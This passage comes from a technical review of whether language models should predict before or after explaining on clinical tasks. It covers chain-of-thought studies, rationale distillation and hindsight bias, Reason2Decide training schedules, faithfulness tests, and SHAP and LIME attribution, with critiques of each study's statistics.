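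The result may not hold for tasks that a model can solve only by writing out intermediate steps. It is unclear whether predicting a death from a hospital record is such a task.

### Accuracy when the model must quote its evidence

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, compared the two orders using quotations as explanations instead of free text. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now several generations old, had to label a document and quote the passages that supported the label.

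The researchers took about 300 items from each of five datasets. MultiRC has questions about short passages, SciFact has scientific claims to check against abstracts, and WikiAttack has Wikipedia comments that may contain personal attacks. Evidence Inference asks which of two treatments a study found more effective, and HealthFC has health claims to check against reviews or clinical trials. None of them uses patient records. These were the accuracies, in percent:

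| Dataset | GPT-4: label only | GPT-4: label first | GPT-4: evidence first | Gemini: label only | Gemini: label first | Gemini: evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| WikiAttack | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 76.7 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
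| HealthFC | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

Elbakian and Carton report that requiring evidence clearly helped on the last two datasets, which have long documents, and made little difference on the others. But the gains on long documents are partly in doubt, because the counts in the paper imply that the evidence-first accuracies exclude responses without a valid quotation. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4 gave no valid quotation for 121 of the 300 items, and its 88.8% accuracy is 159 correct labels out of the remaining 179. If the excluded items were harder than average, comparing this figure with label-only accuracy overstates the benefit of asking for evidence first. Gemini's result on HealthFC doesn't have this problem, since only one response was excluded, but the gain was just 3.2 points.

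GPT-4's largest gain, from 73.3% to 83.5% on HealthFC, came when it gave the label first. The quotations can't have caused it, because the model wrote them after the label. The sample answers in the prompt may have shown the model what sort of evidence to look for, or this figure may also leave out some failed responses.

GPT-4 was more accurate on four of the five datasets when it gave the label before the explanation. The paper reports significant differences on three of these (MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC) and none for Gemini, although the introduction says that order does not matter. The three differences are between 3.6 and 5.2 points. With 300 items, the margin of error for a difference between two independent sets of answers is more than five points. A test that compares the answers item by item can detect smaller differences, but the paper doesn't name its test. At most, this is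 modest evidence that giving the explanation first made an old model slightly less accurate.

The paper also shows how a label can limit the evidence quoted after it. One SciFact claim was that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells, but according to the first sentence of the abstract, such cells can look markedly different. GPT-4 wrongly labelled the claim "no information" and, consistent with that label, quoted nothing. Given only that first sentence, it correctly answered "contradict".

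Quotations could still be useful if poor ones indicated that a prediction was likely to be wrong. When GPT-4 was asked for evidence first, its quotations on SciFact matched those chosen by human annotators with an F1 of 0.76 if its label was right and 0.11 if it was wrong. On HealthFC, the scores were 0.37 and 0.29, too close to be much use as a warning. The large gap on SciFact may arise partly because an abstract with no evidence about a claim has no correct passage to quote, so a model that wrongly labels the claim as supported must also quote the wrong evidence.

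### A diagnosis and three sentences

A request for an explanation can affect the prediction even when the prediction comes first, because the request is part of the prompt. Shin, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*, asked four models to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people using ten clinical variables. In one experiment the models gave only the diagnosis, and in another they added three sentences of explanation.

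| Model | F1, diagnosis only | F1, diagnosis and explanation | Errors among 122 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 0.972 | 1, then 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.961 | 0.958 | 3, then 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.987 | 0.958 | 1, then 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.972 | 0.972 | 2, then 2 |

The four models made three more errors in total, which could easily be chance. The comparison also favours the diagnosis-only prompts, because trying more combinations of prompt format and number of examples tends to make the best result look better. Shin and colleagues reported each model's best result from 8 or 16 combinations for the diagnosis-only prompts, but from only four for the prompts with explanations.

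No clinician reviewed the explanations. Shin and colleagues ran the same case 30 times and measured how similar the explanations were. The average similarity was above 0.95 out of 1, but they point out that this shows only that the text was reproducible, not that it was accurate.

The repeated runs also show a limit of predict-then-explain. GPT-4o classified one healthy participant as having Parkinson's in 24 of 30 runs and as healthy in the other six. The input was identical each time, so differences in the participant's data can't explain the change in diagnosis. An explanation that confidently supports one diagnosis leaves out that the model could have given the other for the same input.

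Other clinical comparisons are also inconclusive. *CardioLens* (2026), a benchmark of heart MRI scans, tested moving the rationale before the answer in two models. The effects differed, and neither order was consistently better. Prompting for reasoning often lowered recall, the share of real findings that a model reports, even when accuracy or precision rose. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, the model named the right diagnosis first in 55% of cases with a chain-of-thought prompt, compared with 61% for human experts, but accuracy did not differ overall between the methods.

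### Chain of thought on clinical text

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compared explaining first with not explaining at all. It tested 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks in nine languages, using one prompt for the answer alone and another for a step-by-step analysis followed by the answer.

The analysis lowered the average score of 82 models, or 86.3% of those tested. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7, DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. About a dozen of the declines were smaller than one point, but the largest gain was only 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four models with differently worded prompts, and the scores fell each time.

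They conclude that stronger models cope better with chain of thought, which is true of relative losses but not absolute ones. The strongest fifth of models lost 5.8% of their score on average, and the weakest fifth lost 9.9%. But because the weakest models had lower scores to begin with, they lost slightly less than 2 points on average, while the strongest lost about 2.4.

Wu and colleagues blame two things for the decline, errors that build up over long reasoning and reasoning that strays from the clinical facts. Their evidence comes from several analyses:

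- They sorted each model's responses by the length of the reasoning. For GPT-4o, the relative loss grew from roughly 5% to 15% as the reasoning got longer.
- The loss was smaller when the reasoning covered more of the medical concepts in the input.
- Reasoning that ended in a wrong answer contained more numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count.
- Another model, o3, checked the reasoning on three hospital tasks, one of which was predicting death. It found unsupported or medically false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses and in 23% to 28% of those from three open models. A clinician's review also found past conditions that the reasoning treated as current.

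The last result is direct evidence that the reasoning often isn't supported by the record, but the others are correlations. A confusing case might make a model both write more and reason incorrectly, without the length causing the errors. Wu and colleagues compared both prompts on the same cases, which rules out the simplest version of this objection, but randomly assigning length limits to the reasoning would be a better test.

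The 86.3% also isn't the share of models that got worse at clinical prediction, because many of the tasks involve extracting terms, assigning codes or writing summaries. Some tasks require an exact structure for scoring, and a long analysis might lead a model to break that format without worsening its understanding. For their analysis of medical concepts, the researchers kept only models that gave valid responses at least 90% of the time under chain of thought, so format failures may account for some of the losses elsewhere.

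### Copying from shared reasoning

In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) tested the shared-reasoning arrangement by training five small models to imitate simple classifiers with known rules. One classifier was a decision tree that approved or refused fictional mortgage applications based on facts such as the applicant's income and age.

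For each application, the model first wrote a short code such as 1,0,0,0,1. The last digit was the outcome, and the others recorded the decisions that led to it. The model then received the command "ANSWER" or "EXPLAIN" and responded using the application and the code. It did this separately for each command, so neither the answer nor the explanation could influence the other. The training examples included the code, the answer and the explanation.

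Cahlik and colleagues measured how often the explanation reached the same outcome as the answer. In models trained without the code, the two matched for 82% to 87.5% of the mortgages. With the code, they matched for every mortgage in all five models. On a harder, purely numerical decision tree with seven levels, the code raised agreement from about chance (43.5% to 50.5%) to at least 99.5%.

But on the harder tree, adding the code improved the answers and made the explanations worse. Without the code, the explanations reached the right outcome at least 97.5% of the time, while the answers were right only about half the time. With the code, both were right 71.5% to 87.5% of the time. The explanations repeated the code's mistakes. In Llama 3 8B, the explanation agreed with the code at every level of the tree, including where the code was wrong.

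To check that the models were copying, the researchers randomly flipped digits in Llama 3 8B's codes. Almost all the changes carried over into both the answers and the explanations, so the code had a causal effect on both, which agreement alone could not have shown.

If the answer depends on all the digits in the code, an explanation that copies them is faithful, because it describes what determined the answer. But the last digit is the outcome, and the answer might simply repeat it. The explanation would then list four decisions that didn't affect the answer. The researchers flipped both the intermediate decisions and the outcomes, but they don't report whether changing an intermediate decision alone changed the answer, which would be a more informative test.

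Copying also shifts the problem from the explanation to the reasoning. Suppose that in the invented case, the ward code leads the model to reason that the man is old and frail and therefore at high risk. The prediction copies "high risk", and the explanation copies "old and frail". They agree, but neither shows that the ward code influenced the prediction. In a test like the one by Mayne and colleagues, the explanation would mislead the reader into expecting the same prediction for an equally old and frail man from another ward.

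The mortgage task largely avoids this problem because the researchers knew the correct steps and trained the models to write them down. Nobody has a list of correct steps for predicting death from a hospital record.

### Reasoning the reader doesn't see

Many current models reason before they show an answer. If such a model displays its prediction first and its explanation second, the output looks like predict-then-explain, but it actually follows

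P(r, y, e | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r) × P(e | x, r, y)

When the prediction comes first, the visible explanation can't affect it, but the hidden reasoning can. Unlike with shared reasoning, the model has access to its prediction when it writes the explanation, so it can tailor the explanation to the prediction.

If a model has already settled on a diagnosis in its thinking, asking it to explain first may change only the order in which it reports the diagnosis and the explanation. *MamaReason* (2026) used a rule to detect when a clinical model had stated a diagnosis in its thinking. That diagnosis matched the final one in 84 of 91 cases for a version trained by reinforcement learning and in 67 of 72 for one trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the text written after that point seldom changed the diagnosis. These cases were not typical, because the model's first attempt had failed in 108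 of the 163.

A model without hidden reasoning may also settle on an answer before it writes anything, because it processes the whole record before producing its first word. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured steady confidence from the start of some models' reasoning, which is consistent with this.

Hidden reasoning also complicates the study by Wu and colleagues, because some of their models reason before answering even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. The study tested eight sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off. With the answer-only prompt, thinking raised the score at every size, by roughly 2 to 6 points. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.9 without thinking and 40.0 with it. When the prompt also asked for a written analysis, the thinking version's score fell to 37.1, and scores also fell for six of the other seven thinking versions.

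For these models, reasoning before the answer helped with clinical text, but asking for a further visible analysis usually hurt. The results suggest that the written analysis is the problem, although the study's title implies that reasoning itself is. Researchers who compare prediction-first and explanation-first prompts on a reasoning model need to turn its thinking off, or at least examine the hidden text, because otherwise the model may reason before answering under both prompts.

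## Training a model to predict and explain

A prompt can change the order in which a model predicts and explains without changing the model itself. Researchers can also teach a model to explain its predictions by fine-tuning it, which adjusts its parameters using example outputs. This takes thousands of example explanations, which hospitals rarely have, so many researchers get them from a second language model that is given the correct answers.

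### Explanations written in hindsight

A stronger model, the teacher, receives a patient's record and the correct outcome, and explains why the record fits the outcome. Researchers call this explanation a synthetic rationale. They then train a smaller model, the student, to produce it from the record alone.

Training lowers a loss, which is the negative log-probability that the student gives to the target text. Write x for the record, y for the correct label and e for the teacher's explanation. The loss depends on what the target contains and in which order:

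Label only: L = −log P(y | x)

Rationale first: L = −log P(e | x) − log P(y | x, e)

Label first: L = −log P(y | x) − log P(e | x, y)

The label-first loss includes the whole label-only loss. The rationale-first loss has no term for predicting from the record alone, so the student is only trained to predict with the teacher's explanation in its context.

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, tested whether synthetic rationales help a model predict dementia within five years. Their data cover 42,566 people, of whom 8,802 developed dementia and 33,764 were matched controls. The records are sparse, with about 18 of 1,167 possible entries per person. The teacher model, GPT-5.4, wrote each rationale as either a paragraph of six to eight sentences or three short steps ending in a conclusion. It had to use only evidence in the record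 and leave out the label.

The researchers tested every combination of three kinds of target, three training-set sizes, four learning rates, two student models and seven decoding settings (rules for picking each next token), for a total of 504 configurations.

| Training target | Mean ROC-AUC | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.849 |
| Paragraph, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 |
| Three steps, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 |

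Increasing the training set from 1,533 to 15,323 records didn't close the gap. The label-only average rose from 0.707 to 0.771, while the paragraph version gained only 0.030 and the three-step version had no significant gain.

The experiment's 504 configurations came from only 72 trained models, each scored under seven decoding settings on the same 853 people. The paper's p-values, some below 10⁻⁵⁰, come from tests that treat these overlapping results as independent. This matters little, though, because even the best rationale-first configuration scored below the label-only median of 0.755.

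### Checking the rationales themselves

Poor rationales would be the obvious cause, so Su and colleagues had a clinical expert rate a sample of those written by the teacher model, GPT-5.4. Average ratings for men's records ranged from 7.83 for fidelity to the record to 8.67 for logic, and those for women's records ranged from 7.00 to 8.00. The sample was probably small, because every average is a multiple of one sixth. The expert did not rate the student models' explanations, so the good ratings don't show that the records supported them.

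As a second check, the researchers put five worked examples with rationales into the prompts of models they hadn't fine-tuned. Mean ROC-AUC was 0.648, compared with 0.552 for a plain prompt and 0.563 for a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They conclude that the rationales carry useful information. However, the examples also showed the models correct answers and how to use the probability scale. Testing the same five examples without rationales would have separated these effects.

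### Moving the label to the front

The most informative experiment kept the paragraph rationales and changed only their position. These are the ROC-AUC scores:

| Training target | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale first | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label first | 0.814 | 0.788 |

When the label came before the rationale, both models predicted at least as well as they did without rationales, so the text of the rationales can't be what hurt the predictions.

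Su and colleagues attribute the damage to hindsight. The teacher had the outcome when it wrote the explanations, so in training the student predicts each label after an explanation that supports the correct one. For a new patient, the student has to write the explanation without the outcome, and then bases its label on that explanation. Both models come to rely on text that was reliable in training but isn't reliable in use.

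This is so harmful because, when the explanation gives the label away, the student can nearly maximize log P(y | x, e) by reading the explanation's conclusion, without learning anything about dementia. It can then learn which patients are at risk only through the first term of the loss, where a few decisive words are outnumbered by more than a hundred others. The student's mistakes fit this account. The best rationale-first model raised 86 false alarms, compared with 26 for the best label-only model. It often treated high body weight or smoking as sufficient evidence. Both are plausible to mention when explaining why someone will develop dementia, but they are also common in people who won't.

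Telling the teacher not to mention the label may not help. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that such instructions reduced the word overlap between the reasoning and the answer but made the reasoning depend more on the answer, because avoiding something requires keeping track of it. Having the teacher first write an abstract outline of the reasoning reduced both the overlap and the dependence.

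Part of the lost accuracy may come from the explanation turning a graded risk into a yes or no before the model gives its label. *GLoC-EHR* trained a student model in the same way, with the rationale before the label, on three hospital outcomes, including death. The student's average ROC-AUC was 0.658, compared with 0.873 for a version that answered directly, and 99.8% of the student's probabilities were below 0.02 or above 0.98.

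Suppose a model gives every future case a 40% risk and everyone else 20%. It ranks them perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 1. Now suppose it instead writes an argument for dementia 40% of the time for future cases and 20% of the time for everyone else, and then answers with certainty. Its ROC-AUC is

0.4 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.60

The second model has learned the same information, but a single explanation per person doesn't reveal it. Averaging the model's answers over many sampled explanations would recover the 40% and the 20%. Doing the same for the dementia models would show how much of their loss comes from relying on a single explanation.

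### What the order test leaves open

The order test gives one score for each model and order. Its settings must have differed from those of the main experiment, because its rationale-first score of 0.738 is higher than the main experiment's best score of 0.698. With 853 test subjects, label-first training's lead over label-only training (0.032 and 0.017) could be chance, but its lead over rationale-first training (0.076 and 0.112) is much less likely to be. Both student models are small, and a larger model might write better explanations for itself.

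A check on cardiovascular disease provides weaker evidence. In one Qwen3-8B run each, label-only training scored 0.669 and rationale-first training scored 0.632, a difference that chance could produce with 171 cases in the test set. At the models' fixed cut-off, the rationale-first version found more of the cases (12.3% compared with 2.9%), but both figures are far too low to be useful.

An older study outside medicine found the same advantage for putting the label first, and suggests the advantage has little to do with reasoning. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models on commonsense questions. On one dataset, GPT-2 got 63.1% right after label-only training, 67.2% with the rationale first and 70.9% with the label first. When the researchers shuffled the words of each rationale, the label-first model still got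 69.6%, while the rationale-first model fell to 34.6%. The words after the label apparently help a model learn which features of the question matter, even if they form no argument.

In that study, rationale-first training still beat label-only training. Dementia prediction may differ from commonsense questions because a patient's record doesn't determine the outcome, so a teacher given the outcome can always generate reasons for it.

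Su and colleagues didn't test whether the label-first explanations are faithful. The students learn to produce what GPT-5.4 would write about a patient with a given outcome, and GPT-5.4 had no information about what the students' predictions depend on. Label-first training also rules out causal faithfulness, which is why *SCOTT* (2023), an earlier method for training students on rationales, put the rationale first.

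### Rationale-first training that worked

Two clinical systems predict well with models that explain before answering, and both went beyond imitating a teacher. *GLoC-EHR* followed the imitation stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own explanations and is rewarded for correct answers and for citing findings that appear in the record. Average ROC-AUC rose from 0.658 to 0.866, almost as high as when the model answers directly. This fits the hindsight account, because the model is now trained to predict after its own explanations instead of the teacher's.

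The share of cited findings that matched nothing in the record fell from 58% to 44%. It stayed at 58% in a version trained without the rewards and training terms for evidence, even though that version predicted just as accurately. Training the model to predict correctly was therefore not enough to make the record support its explanations. Because the matching compares words, some of the remaining 44% may be paraphrases of findings that are in the record, but the share is still high.

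The researchers also hid an explanation's cited entries in one of the model's two views of the record, then had the model answer again. The answers changed about as much as when they hid the same number of uncited entries. The test therefore doesn't support the faithfulness of the citations, but it doesn't prove they were unfaithful either, because the model could still find traces of the cited entries in its other view, a summary of the whole record.

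*ReMedi* has a medical model write its own rationales and keeps those that lead to the right answer. When the model gets a case wrong, *ReMedi* has it try again with the correct answer as a hint and discards any rationale that mentions the hint. A second round of training teaches the model to prefer rationales with right answers to those with wrong ones. Accuracy at predicting readmission within 15 days was 69.2% after label-only training, 84.4% after training on the selected rationales and 90.5% after the second round.

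These figures contradict the dementia result, but the final model's reported specificity of 100% casts doubt on them. It would mean the model never predicted readmission for a patient who wasn't readmitted. Readmission is hard to predict, and even the best model in *GLoC-EHR* reached a ROC-AUC of only 0.81 for readmission within 30 days. Perfect specificity is more likely to come from a flaw in the data or the scoring than from better reasoning.

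*ReMedi* also includes a rare human check of coherence. Annotators read 80 responses and judged whether the reasoning matched the prediction. The two matched in 92.5% of cases for ReMedi and 60% for KARE, an earlier system that learns prediction and explanation as separate tasks. In one outcome group, KARE's reasoning matched in only 25% of cases. This group was the patients who weren't readmitted, according to the paper's table, but those who were readmitted, according to its text.

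### Explaining a prediction that may be wrong

Label-first training also has a mismatch between training and use. The student is trained to explain only correct labels, but in use it has to explain its own predictions, some of which are wrong. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. One remedy from other kinds of text generation is scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces the correct text in a model's training context with the model's own output.

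Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025), in *Reason2Decide*, applied this idea to labels. They used T5, a family of small language models with 77 to 800 million parameters. Write y\* for the correct label, ŷ for the model's own prediction and e\* for the reference explanation. Training has two stages:

1. The model learns only to explain. The loss is −log P(e\* | x).
2. The model learns to predict and explain together. For each example:
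   - The prediction loss is L_pred = −log P(y\* | x).
   - The model makes its own prediction ŷ. A random draw then picks the label ỹ that goes into the explanation prompt. It is ŷ with probability π and y\* otherwise.
   - The explanation loss is L_expl = −log P(e\* | x, ỹ).
   - The total is L = α L_pred + (1 − α) L_expl.

Over T training steps, π is zero for the first 5%. After that, at step t,

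π = min(0.9, (t − 0.05T) / 0.6T)

The weight α rises from 0 to 0.7 during the first 5% and then stays there. With 10,000 steps, the schedule looks like this:

| Step | Chance of using the model's own label (π) | Weight on prediction (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0, then starts to rise | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 3,500 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 5,900 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

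The cap of 0.9 keeps some correct labels in use until the end of training, so that the model's errors don't compound. After training, the model makes a prediction and then explains it.

### Results on triage calls and biomedical questions

The main test used notes from a telephone health line in Alberta, Canada. A nurse writes up each call and picks one of 12 dispositions, from home care to calling an ambulance. There were about 171,000 notes for training and 9,700 for testing. The other two datasets, PubMedQA and BioASQ, contain questions about biomedical research.

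Hasan and colleagues compared their method with label-only training and with Distilling Step-by-Step, which trains a model to predict and to explain as separate tasks. The scores are macro F1, which averages over the possible answers and weights rare and common ones equally. The middle column shows the better of two versions.

| Dataset | Model | Label only | Distilling Step-by-Step | Reason2Decide |
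|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | T5-Small | 52.7 | 52.7 | 55.9 |
| Triage | T5-Base | 57.1 | 54.5 | 59.9 |
| Triage | T5-Large | 56.9 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| PubMedQA | T5-Small | 52.2 | 53.6 | 55.0 |
| PubMedQA | T5-Base | 57.3 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| PubMedQA | T5-Large | 59.6 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| BioASQ | T5-Small | 64.8 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| BioASQ | T5-Base | 53.7 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| BioASQ | T5-Large | 66.8 | 65.7 | 66.6 |

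The gains on triage are consistent, though small for the largest model. General models without this training did far worse on triage, with Qwen-3-32B scoring 28.0. The BioASQ test set has only 82 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by more than a point. A medical model without any fine-tuning scored 79.1 on it.

The PubMedQA scores look low for models that were about 95% accurate. This is probably because the test set included "maybe" answers but the training examples, as the same group noted in a later paper, did not. A model that never answers "maybe" gets zero for that class and can't score above 66.7.

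Removing scheduled sampling from T5-Base lowered its triage score from 59.9 to 57.3 but barely changed how closely its explanations resembled the reference text (BLEU 22.7 with it, 22.6 without). Scheduled sampling was meant to make the explanations fit the predictions, and neither score measures that.

A judge model came closer by rating how well each explanation justified the predicted disposition. With T5-Large, Reason2Decide averaged 4.43 out of 5, and the better competing method averaged 4.19. But the judge, Qwen-3-8B, had also written the reference explanations that the models were trained to imitate, so it may have favored explanations in its own style.

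### A nurse's reasons and a model's reasons

The nurses' original rationales are guideline criteria, such as an earache with moderate pain that treatment hasn't controlled. In an experiment with 12% of the triage data, T5-Small learned to reproduce these rationales. Reason2Decide's explanations were closer to the nurses' text than the rival method's were (BLEU 26.6 versus 24.9).

A score for resemblance to a human explanation is not evidence of faithfulness. This training can even reward unfaithful explanations, because the explanation loss depends on the nurse's words and not on what affected the prediction. If a model sends a caller to the emergency department because the call came late at night, it still gets the lowest explanation loss by writing about the earache, as the nurse did.

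The main triage results compare the models' explanations with ones that Qwen-3-8B generated from the note and the nurse's decision, not with explanations written by nurses. These reference explanations are therefore hindsight rationales, like those in the dementia study.

Training a model to explain itself faithfully would require target explanations that depend on the model's own behavior. Cheah and colleagues point out that researchers cannot prepare these targets once and reuse them, because the right explanation differs between models and changes as a model trains. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses constructed "pseudo-faithful" explanations, which are more likely to pass faithfulness tests than the model's original ones.

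A model that can predict what influenced its answers may still not mention those influences in its explanations. Cheah and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to predict whether a factor had influenced their answers. The models became much better at this, but they didn't start naming those factors when explaining their answers.

### Correct reasons for the wrong label

Reason2Decide's scheduled sampling has a flaw, which its developers described in a follow-up paper. When the prompt contains the model's own label and that label is wrong, the target explanation still supports the correct one. For example, if a nurse sent a gasping infant to the emergency department but the model predicts a doctor's visit within 24 hours, the prompt asks for an explanation of the 24-hour visit, while the target says that the infant needs immediate care. The model learns to disregard the label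 it is supposed to explain instead of writing an explanation coherent with it.

Hasan, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Reason2Decide-C*, made two changes. The model's own label now goes into the prompt mainly when the model is confident in it. A third loss also trains the model to recover the label from the explanation ê that it generates:

L = α L_pred + (1 − α) L_expl − 0.1 log P(ỹ | ê)

To measure coherence, they gave the trained model only its explanation and checked which disposition it chose. These are the results for T5-Base on triage:

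| Measure | Reason2Decide | Reason2Decide-C |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 of the predictions | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Explanation alone leads to the model's own prediction | 45.3% | 86.3% |
| Explanation alone leads to the correct disposition | 37.6% | 59.4% |
| Reference explanation alone leads to the correct disposition | 46.6% | 82.9% |

The last row suggests that much of the improvement is in reading explanations rather than writing them. The original model was never trained to predict from an explanation alone, and it failed more than half the time even with the reference text. The new loss trains this skill. On a dataset of structured diagnoses, the original model predicted almost perfectly from the case but scored near zero from either kind of explanation. Those low scores reflect the unfamiliar input more than the quality of the explanations. A separate model trained to read explanations from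 both systems would give a fairer comparison.

Greater coherence also removes some warnings of wrong predictions, because a mismatch between explanation and prediction can prompt a nurse to check. After the change, explanations pointed to the model's own prediction 86.3% of the time but to the correct disposition only 59.4% of the time. *Reason2Decide-C* involved no clinicians, and it states that recovering the label doesn't establish that an explanation reflects how the model decided.

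### More explanations or more cases

Explanations from people avoid some of these problems, but they take staff time that could go into labeling more cases. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on cancer pathology reports in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* The models had to identify which of 69 body sites a cancer started in. Specialists had highlighted 99,125 passages, averaging 14 words each, that justified the diagnosis. These passages are extracts rather than free text, and the models classified reports without generating any text.

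The researchers trained two models on 87,252 reports, then added either 96,679 of the highlighted passages or the same number of further labeled reports.

| Training data | Model 1: accuracy | Model 1: macro F1 | Model 2: accuracy | Model 2: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports and passages | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports and more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

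Adding reports improved every measure more than adding highlighted passages did, although the difference was small for the second model, which has an extra attention mechanism. Metzner and colleagues recommend spending annotators' time on new reports if accuracy is the goal. However, their comparison is based on the number of items rather than the hours spent annotating them. A full report has about 40 times as many words as a passage, and someone who has just read a report to label it can highlight a passage with little extra effort.

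Training on the passages made the second model's attention overlap slightly more with what specialists had highlighted. But for one of its two attention mechanisms, adding more reports achieved about the same overlap. Attention is also only a rough guide to what a model uses.

The researchers also deleted the highlighted passages from the reports and trained the models on what was left. The first model's accuracy was 0.881, compared with 0.885 for full reports, and the second model's was 0.900 either way. The models could identify the cancer's origin almost as well without the passages that specialists considered decisive, so an explanation that quotes such a passage may still be unfaithful.

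## Supplying evidence and attribution scores to the explanation step

Developers can also put evidence into the prompt before a language model writes its explanation. The model may have produced this evidence in an earlier step, for instance by listing the usual signs of each disease it suspects. Alternatively, a separate predictor, such as a small neural network or a set of decision trees, makes the prediction, and an attribution method scores how much each entry in the patient's record contributed to it. The language model then only puts the prediction and scores into words.

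With a predictor f, a record x and an attribution method A, the second arrangement is

ŷ = f(x), s = A(f, x), e ~ P(e | x, ŷ, s)

Some systems give the language model only part of x, or none of it. The language model can't change the prediction ŷ, and the scores s are its only information about how the predictor produced ŷ.

### Reasoning from symptoms to diseases and back

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, had a language model produce its own evidence. Their system, Dual-Inf, does differential diagnosis, which means listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, with reasons for each. The same model carries out every step:

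1. It reads the case and lists possible diagnoses, each with the findings that support it.
2. Given those diagnoses, it recalls the symptoms, examination findings and test results that each one usually produces.
3. It checks the reasons from step 1 against the case and the recalled findings, drops those that look wrong and adds any it missed. It marks a diagnosis with fewer than three supporting reasons as doubtful.
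4. It returns to step 1 with the doubtful diagnoses as feedback, for at most five rounds.

Zhou and colleagues collected 570 short cases from textbooks and MedQA, used 10 to develop their prompts, and tested the system on the other 560. The cases averaged 114 words. Physicians wrote the reference answers, which gave about three reasons for each diagnosis.

With GPT-4, Dual-Inf reached an interpretation accuracy of 0.446, based on how many reasons GPT-4o judged to match the physicians'. The best baseline, which sampled five chains of thought and kept the most consistent answer, scored 0.334. Diagnostic accuracy rose less, from 0.472 to 0.533. In a review of 100 flawed outputs, factual errors fell from 17 with the baseline to about 8 with Dual-Inf, but 76 of Dual-Inf's explanations still lacked at least two pieces of evidence, compared with 89 of the baseline's.

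Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the method made 15 calls to the model (five rounds of three steps) and the baseline made five. Step 3 also adds reasons, and it is unclear whether the score penalizes surplus ones, because it is the number of correct interpretations divided by the "total number of interpretations", which could mean the model's or the physicians'.

These scores don't measure faithfulness, but the three-reason rule does let the reasons influence the result, because a diagnosis with too few reasons is reconsidered. A drawback is that the rule favors diseases with many textbook signs over those that a single decisive finding would establish.

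The main weakness is step 2, where the model checks its reasoning against its own memory. If GPT-4 wrongly associates a symptom with a disease, it can make the same mistake in both directions, and the check will pass. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that false recollections could harm the results and suggest using stronger models.

### How attribution methods assign scores

Three methods are common when a separate predictor makes the prediction. SHAP treats the inputs as players who share credit for a result. Let v(S) be the predictor's output when the inputs in the set S have the patient's real values and all others have reference values, such as those of an average patient. With K inputs in a set N, the score of input k is

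φₖ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{k}} [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

The attribution score for an input k is the average change in the model's prediction when k switches from its reference value to the patient's value, taken over every order in which the inputs could be switched. The scores for all inputs add up to the difference between the prediction for the patient and the reference prediction.

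Suppose that the reference for the invented patient is a 51-year-old from another ward, and that the predictor gives these risks:

| Ward | Age | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 51 | 0.27 |
| Other | 81 | 0.31 |
| 7C | 51 | 0.80 |
| 7C | 81 | 0.82 |

The ward code adds 0.53 if it is switched first and 0.51 if it is switched second, so its score is the average, 0.52. Age adds 0.04 or 0.02, so its score is 0.03. The two scores sum to 0.55, which is 0.82 − 0.27.

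The scores depend heavily on the choice of reference patient. If the reference patient had also come from ward 7C, the ward code would score zero and age would score 0.02. Both sets of scores are correct, but an explanation based on the second set would leave out the ward.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words, and runs the predictor on each. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates the predictor's outputs, and the copies closest to the original count most in the fit. The weights in that sum are the attribution scores.

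Integrated Gradients needs a predictor whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, such as a neural network. It moves all the inputs in a straight line from a reference x′ to the patient's values x and adds up how sensitive the output is to each one along the way:

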